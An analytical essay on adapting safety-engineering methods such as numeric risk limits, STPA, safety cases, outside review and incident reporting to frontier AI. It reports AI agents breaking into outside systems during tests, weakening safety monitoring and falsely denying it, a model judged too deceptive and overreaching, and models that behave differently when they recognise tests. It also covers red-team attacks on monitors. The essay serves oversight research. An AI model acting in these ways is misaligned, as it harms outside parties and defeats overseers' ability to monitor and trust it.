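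The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. A system that relies on one AI model for a critical decision would break this rule. Adding a second copy of the model as a check might not help, because both copies could make the same mistake.

A risk limit for AI would also need a unit, such as catastrophes per conversation or per day. If a developer allowed one catastrophe per billion conversations, and users had a billion conversations a day with its model, the limit would allow an average of one catastrophe a day.

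### Which AI limits have numbers

Most AI developers use capability thresholds instead of accident rates. A threshold is a capability, such as attacking well-defended computer networks without help, and the developer adds safeguards once a model has it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such thresholds don't necessarily replace an estimate of risk, and can leave unstated how much risk the developer will tolerate.

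Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is 20 per cent riskier than the last and developers accept each increase as small, the tenth new model will be about six times as risky as the original. A reactor's risk limit prevents this drift because it stays the same when a neighbouring plant becomes more dangerous.

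One developer, xAI, did publish numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI did not convert these limits on test scores into a chance of harm. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions of a restricted question would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

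xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, no longer appears to include either number. The company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and to leave a safety margin, but it also writes that the probability of losing control of a model is hard to predict. Other developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no public safety framework for some of the companies it assessed.

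Another developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying their likelihood, their severity and how hard they are to detect or control. If each factor runs from 1 to 4 and two hazards are both easy to detect, a catastrophic but very unlikely one scores 4, the same as a trivial but very likely one. By contrast, the US military's risk matrix rates any potentially fatal hazard as medium or higher unless engineers eliminate it.

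No regulator seems to have set a tolerated probability for an AI catastrophe. Laws in California and New York define how much harm counts as a catastrophe but don't set an acceptable probability. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

| Who set the limit | What it covers | Number | Unit |
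|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| FAA | Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour, for each type of failure |
| xAI, 2025 | Answers to restricted questions | 1 in 20 | Per restricted question in a test |
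| xAI, 2025 | Dishonest answers | 1 in 2 | Share of answers on MASK |
| California and New York | Catastrophic harm from AI | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Size of harm, with no probability |

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out a common limit from expected harm. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They do this with and without AI and add up the differences. Their figures imply that public access to a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would cause roughly $67 billion of extra damage a year. To keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

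That target is very uncertain. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and present them as illustrations. They took the global cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, from an outside estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the target would vary from 7.5 to 0.75 per cent. They also compare a year's total from many crimes with a legal threshold meant for a single incident. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

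Their fallback is a capability threshold based on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so the rule still depends on whether the model ever succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would have a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten trials and not triggering the rule.

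### A million deaths once in 2,000 years

A government that wanted a number could borrow the US Army's natural-disaster rule of 1955. Hellman puts the toll of natural disasters at about 500 American deaths a year. If AI accidents may kill the same number on average, the tolerated annual chance $p$ of an accident that kills $D$ people is

$$p = \frac{500}{D}$$

The limit would allow a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one million people, or about 2.5 per cent over 50 years. This limit covers the whole country, so if ten developers shared it equally, each would be allowed a 1 in 20,000 chance a year.

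Many people would reject this rule, partly because they would blame the developer for the deaths. The rule also equates a single disaster that kills a million people with 500 deaths a year for 2,000 years, though a country could cope with the second far more easily. It would allow an accident that killed all 340 million Americans once in 680,000 years on average, and it does not count deaths abroad. Hellman notes the argument that expected deaths cannot measure how bad human extinction would be, because extinction would also prevent later generations from living.

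Other precedents give very different limits. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. Applied to every American, that would allow 34,000 deaths a year, or one accident that kills a million people every 29 years. The commission's goal for people living within a mile of a reactor, applied the same way, would allow 170 deaths a year, or one such accident in about 5,900 years. The limits differ 200-fold because Starr's upper bound equals the everyday risks that people already accept, while the commission allows a reactor to add only a thousandth to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. Both Starr and the commission were setting limits for nuclear power, not for a disaster that could strike a whole country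 at once.

Nobody could confirm any of these rates from experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it met a limit of 1 in 2,000 a year, a country would need about 6,000 years without an accident.

### Khlaaf and West on the arms race

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that appeals to national security are lowering the standards that defence systems have long had to meet. They start from Starr's view that engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. They say governments have not made that decision for AI, so developers and some AI safety groups have made it for them. Khlaaf and West accuse these groups and developers of using a supposed race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to justify fielding AI before anyone has shown that it is safe.

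Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism". Traditional safety engineers ask whether a particular system is safe for a particular job, whereas AI developers test a model's general abilities and how well it follows human intentions. A high score on general puzzles does not show that a model can identify a military target. Khlaaf and West also want tolerances stated as numbers, as they are in the "safety integrity levels" used in industry. At the strictest level, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 would fall in the loosest level, if a restricted answer counts as a failure.

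Their examples include reports that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. Another system estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat, a gap that an ordinary hazard analysis should catch. Khlaaf and West argue that such shortcuts weaken a country because unreliable models miss targets and give enemies new ways to attack its systems. They also fear that lower military standards will spread to civilian infrastructure. In a separate post, the AI Now Institute argues that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide it.

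A defender of faster adoption can argue that military standards have always allowed for urgency. The US system safety standard sets no maximum risk for most weapons, and it lets a sufficiently senior official accept a high risk. Delaying adoption is also dangerous if a rival's AI can break into American networks. Khlaaf and West called claims about AI's abilities speculative in April 2025, but a year later two models completed the 32-step network attack. General capability tests revealed that danger, and a test of one military application could easily have missed it.

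Their history also makes the older standards look better than they were. They say elected representatives and regulators set the limits through a democratic process. That description fits civilian reactors better than nuclear weapons, whose limits came from secret studies and private discussions between officials and laboratory engineers. For decades afterward, the government kept weapons in service that did not meet those limits.

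The reply is convincing about AI's abilities but less so about procedure. Success in a simulated network attack might justify quickly using a model to find holes in the military's own networks, but it does not show that the model can choose targets. Under the system safety standard, somebody has to estimate a risk before a named official accepts it. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy contains no such estimate, and its 30-day deployment goal leaves little time to make one. Events since Khlaaf and West's paper support them on that point.

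### Probabilistic risk assessment without failure rates

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to count. Johnson describes four steps for a reactor. Analysts define the outcomes they fear, such as core damage, and list the events that could start an accident. They then diagram the failures that would have to follow for each event to lead to one of those outcomes, and use the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to calculate the probability of each sequence.

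Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that analysts cannot divide a frontier model into parts with known failure rates. Training produces the model's decision rules without anyone writing them, and more training can change them, so a previously measured failure rate may no longer apply. A model may also fail in a way that analysts did not anticipate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas a reactor operator can usually tell that a pump has stopped.

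Wisakanto and colleagues keep the diagrams but change their contents. Assessors work through a list of the model's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from an ability to a harm and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

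The method makes assumptions visible, which would have helped with the Osprey's gearbox, but it cannot make the estimates precise. If a path has three steps and assessors know each probability only to within a factor of ten, the combined probability can span a factor of 1,000, as wide as the "remote" band in the military's matrix. Nobody yet has a long accident record against which to check the estimates from Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure.

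The calculation can still show where a small change matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage of a cyberattack, because the attacker has to complete them all. Suppose there are five stages and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 80 per cent. The whole attack's chance of success then rises more than tenfold, from about 3 to 33 per cent. An assessor who looked at any one stage would see only a modest improvement.

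### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, does not need failure rates. Its users look for accidents that happen when every part works as designed, as probably happened on the Nimrod. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which conditions could lead to them.
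2. Map who or what controls each process, including people, software and AI models, and what information they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous command.

Mylius applied these steps to an imagined AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak the company's secrets. One command in the analysis is the order to shut down the agent. Staff might fail to give it during a theft, give it when there is no theft, give it too late, or leave the agent off for too long. In another case, a human checker approves malicious work as trustworthy. The analyst then looks for the cause, which may have nothing to do with the model. For example, the checker may have had too much to read.

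Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. AI developers' published frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. One imagined case cannot show how much more STPA would find than a good workshop, but Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

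Mylius suggests that language models could take over some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines the danger of this by applying STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The concern is sensible because if a model overlooks a hazard in its own design, several copies voting on the answer may all overlook it, much as one short circuit could close every 28-volt switch in an early bomb.

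STPA seems the easiest of these methods to apply to AI because it has always analysed people, software and organisations. However, it does not estimate probabilities, so a developer cannot use it to show that a model meets a numerical limit.

### Safety cases that expire

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment, so its scope is disputed when the model is general-purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled which dangerous events a frontier AI safety case should cover. For example, they agree that giving a model the wrong goal is a hazard, but it is unclear whether some of them count it as one only when the model is also superintelligent and deliberately deceptive.

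Khlaaf and West object that AI developers have changed the meaning of "safety case". Google DeepMind's framework, for example, uses a safety case to set a target for how well safeguards should work. In traditional practice, society or a regulator sets the target first, and the safety case argues that the system meets it. If the developer does both, it can choose a target its system already meets.

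The simplest AI safety case is an argument that a model is not capable of causing the harm in question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an "inability" argument and applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. The paper concludes that even a well-supported case will usually leave some doubt.

xAI made an informal argument of this kind in August 2025. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, so the company relied on training them to refuse clearly harmful requests. By June 2026 xAI was writing that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it no longer offered its models' limited abilities as a reason to rely on refusals. The original claim may have been true, but as a reason for lighter safeguards it lasted ten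 months at most.

The results that Anterola and colleagues collected show how weak the evidence for such a claim can be. A developer arguing in February 2026 that its model could not attack a company network on its own might have relied on a result like that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which did not complete the simulated attack in any of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues list that model's chance of success as below 5 per cent, but ten failures show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it is below about 26 per cent.

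| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The weakest step in an inability argument is inferring that a model cannot complete an attack because it did not complete one in testing. The average number of completed steps was rising while the number of complete attacks stayed at zero, so a reviewer who looked only at complete attacks would have missed the trend. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent when testers gave models ten times the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to state the computing budget it covers, and the argument fails if an attacker can use a larger one.

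### Tests, updates and unplanned uses

Even three million trials without a failure can't show how a model behaves in use if it recognises the tests and behaves differently during them. xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a model might do this, intentionally or not. Developers can watch models in use instead, but xAI points out that most conversations are private, so outsiders will see few of the failures.

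Frequent updates are another problem because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, whereas a shipyard repairing a submarine can restore the affected parts to their certified condition. The European Commission's code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests at chosen points. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it *may* run smaller ones when it updates a model. If a company released a new version every month and did only the annual assessment, 11 of 12 versions would depend on evidence from an earlier one.

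Developers also don't control how people use their models. Customers retrain them, connect them to other software and sell the result to customers of their own. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a model, and there is no standard way to record which systems depend on it. The Nimrod's safety case was wrong about how one crew used one pipe, and a model's developer would have the harder task of anticipating how millions of people will use it.

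A military can avoid part of this problem by assessing the complete system it intends to field, as Khlaaf and West recommend. If a model only drafts maintenance schedules for one type of aircraft, engineers can define its use, freeze the version and ask mechanics to check the hazards. They cannot assess the danger that someone elsewhere will use the same model to attack a network or make a weapon. The developer has to supply that part of the safety case, because the danger depends on who can get the model and what it can help them do.

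Sandia's engineers could not predict everything a burning bomb might do, so they made safety depend on a few simple parts. Designers of an armed drone could do something similar with a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon outside a fixed area, regardless of the AI model's output. They could set a limit on how often the circuit may fail and test whether it meets that limit, although they would also have to consider an enemy who jams its navigation. Such a barrier is much harder to build around a model that answers questions, because a dangerous answer is only text. xAI's filters for biology and chemistry are themselves AI systems, so their failure rates are uncertain for many of the same reasons as the model's.

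## Applying release authority, outside review and accident reporting to AI

Developers cannot yet build a barrier of known reliability around a general-purpose model, so safety depends heavily on who has the authority to hold a model back and how soon they learn that something is wrong. Submarine programs, nuclear plant operators and airlines have established ways of assigning that authority and reporting problems quickly. AI developers have begun to copy some of these methods, mostly by choice.

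### Who can stop a model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI was competing with Anthropic, and Axios reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The decision is good evidence that bad safety results can stop a launch even under commercial pressure. The setback was manageable, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in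 November.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies offer limited evidence that anyone independent can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", a post Anthropic had given to its co-founder and chief science officer in 2024. At both companies, the people who formally accept the risk are also responsible for the success of the business.

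Acquisition officials in American weapons programmes have the same conflict, but they need a user representative's agreement to accept the more serious risks. Neither AI framework provides a similar representative for the people a model might harm. The Navy goes further with submarines by letting engineers who are not responsible for the schedule refuse certification. An AI developer could copy this by giving its head of safety a veto that only the board could override, and only in writing.

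A veto is also more useful if the company has said in advance when it will use it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. He has a point, since a threshold written two years earlier may turn out to be badly chosen, and the military's rules also let a senior official accept a high risk. But that official has to sign for a particular risk in a particular configuration. Without a similar signed record, it is hard to tell later whether the company weighed the risk or ignored it.

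### Stopping a model before release

A decision about release comes too late to prevent some hazards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model could harm an outsider without any customer using it. American weapons programmes already require officials to accept known risks before trials.

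OpenAI has moved in this direction. In its account of developing Astra, OpenAI writes that it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In August the company had told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A safety engineer would want the company to act on that uncertainty, as it did, instead of waiting for proof of danger.

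Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. Calvin objects that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei again cites flexibility.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. The first review, in May, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests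 of the model.

The second review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As a best guess, they still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

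METR had much better access for the third review. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

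METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models. METR's review may have influenced that decision, though the timing alone does not show it.

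Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redaction, but outsiders still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says was often ambiguous.

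### Inspectors, peers and auditors

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR closer, "employee-like access" and set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

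The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar at power plants. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating site and rotates them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The inspectors can enter the control room unannounced, and the commission can order the plant to shut down. The plants pay for most of this through compulsory fees. Inspectors can therefore have real authority over firms that fund them, provided the firms cannot choose the inspectors, remove them or stop paying.

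METR has no such protection. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Funding seems to be a smaller problem. According to its home page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, although AI companies also give it model access and usage credits.

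Gyges is right about authority, but he underrates what a reviewer can do without it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during tests. The company found the fourth only because it was assembling records to share with METR. An invited reviewer can help a company that wants to find its faults. Nobody has seen how the arrangement would work if METR found something that Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet or keep doing. The nuclear commission has legal powers for such cases.

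The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, grade each plant. The institute keeps the grades private, but they affect insurance premiums. Operators take part because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers face a similar risk, and their engineers would understand one another's systems better than most outsiders would.

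AI companies would find this kind of peer review hard to copy because they are rivals. A power company loses few customers by showing another how it maintains a pump, but Anthropic redacted evidence because competitors could use it. Peer review could still cover subjects where secrecy matters less, such as how to isolate a test network. A third party might be able to review the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one team could compare all four without any company seeing the others' secrets.

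Illinois will make outside review compulsory for large frontier developers. From 2028 they will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a year is a long time in this field, and even METR's third review, published in November, covered models from mid-July. An annual audit would be more useful for checking that resident evaluators got the access they asked for than for judging the latest model. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could pass a company whose framework requires very little.

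### Protected reports and legal deadlines

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in American civil aviation have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA cannot punish anyone, and to encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident. The military similarly promises confidentiality to crash witnesses, but NASA's system collects evidence before there is a crash.

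State AI laws instead require the company to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Even with these deadlines, a government could go months without learning that an AI agent had breached its systems. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A deadline that starts when a developer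 discovers an incident does not limit how long discovery takes. American state reports also go to American state officials, not to whoever runs the breached system.

The breach might not have counted under California's definition, which mostly requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In October, ABC News reported two OpenAI cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. Those cases had no obvious outside victim, yet they come closer to California's definition than an intrusion into a government health system does. A useful reporting rule would cover both kinds of incident and require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system as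 well as the regulator.

Late discovery seems to be common. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August had happened in January. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter at the time, and that the gap led it to raise its past estimate of chemical and biological risk. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

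AI developers have an advantage over airlines because an agent usually leaves a transcript, while only the pilot may remember a near miss in the air. A law could require developers to search those transcripts regularly, so that reporting depends less on people's willingness to confess. But logs won't show everything. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and it was actually online. The engineer who makes such a mistake is often the first person able to explain it. California's whistleblower protections help employees who expose their employer, but an engineer who wants to admit their own mistake needs something more like NASA's promise.

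Somebody must also read the reports. Before the Washington collision, the Federal Aviation Administration had access to records of many close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes but did not act on the pattern.

### How to class an incident

The military classifies accidents by the harm they did. That harm is easy to agree on, but this method would put most known AI incidents in the lowest class. METR (2026), in its June progress report, plots agents' misbehaviour on two other scales, *overreach* and *deceptiveness*. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment. A combined system could give each incident a class for its outcome and a score on each of METR's scales.

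| Class | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death, serious injury or damage in the millions of dollars | An agent cuts the power to a hospital (invented) |
| B | An agent enters or changes an outside system without permission | The Medicare breach |
| C | An agent crosses a limit inside the developer | OpenAI's weakened monitoring |
| D | A safeguard blocks the attempt | A firewall stops an agent leaving a test network (invented) |

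Class D matters most for learning, because blocked attempts should far outnumber disasters. The scores would distinguish an agent that entered a real network by mistake from one that knew where it was and hid the fact, even if both did the same damage.

An incident's class should depend on what happened, not on the developer's explanation. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to Calvin's list, and later retreated from that letter. The Army and the civil investigators also stressed different causes of the Washington collision. In July METR set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after such AI incidents and the access they might need. It has since briefly investigated the Hugging Face case.

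### The missing denominator

The military divides aircraft accidents by flight hours, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Nineteen published cases would be alarming if OpenAI's agents had run for a thousand hours, and less so if they had run for a billion. Anthropic's searches show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
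| Cyber tests in which the first search assumed internet access was possible | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, transcripts flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Wider search, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although three incidents appear in both. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so including them is like counting the time aircraft spend parked as flight hours.

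A test by Britain's AI Security Institute produced a far higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 10 and 36 per cent. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary customers. The number of incidents also depends on whether runs or actions are counted. The institute listed 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them involving an OpenAI model. If the other 17 were all by Mythos 5, the test produced nine incidents counted by run, or 17 counted by action.

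A better denominator would be the hours that agents spend working with a given level of access, such as an open internet connection. Suppose one developer reports ten class B incidents in a million such hours and another reports two in 50,000. The second developer reported fewer incidents but had four times the rate.

Even that comparison fails if one company looks harder than the other. If monitoring catches a share $d$ of incidents, the true number is roughly

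$$\text{true incidents} = \frac{\text{reported incidents}}{d}$$

A developer can estimate $d$ by staging incidents and measuring the share its monitors catch. If they catch one in four, ten reports imply about 40 incidents. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate of $d$ would probably be too high. METR has already tested the internal monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic by attacking them. Publishing $d$ beside the number of reports would keep a company from looking worse just because it had improved its monitoring.

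### Delay and paperwork

Holding back a model can increase risk, because customers keep using the old one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its safety training much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so each week of delay left people with the more vulnerable model. The Pentagon's counter-drone rules require officials to record this kind of risk. An AI developer should do the same, and record the risk of releasing the model alongside it. OpenAI's delays lasted weeks, which seems a small drawback after its agents had broken into another company.

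Paperwork is harder to judge. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may catch errors, but it is hardly an independent judge of its own safety. The Nimrod's safety case was also long, even though nobody had looked in the bay. One safeguard is for reviewers to trace a few claims to the raw data, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer.

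New York's 72-hour limit could also pull engineers away from containing an incident to write about it. The US military avoids much of this problem by asking for a brief notice first and giving investigators weeks to explain the accident. An AI developer could likewise report what its agent did and whom it affected within three days, and explain the causes later.
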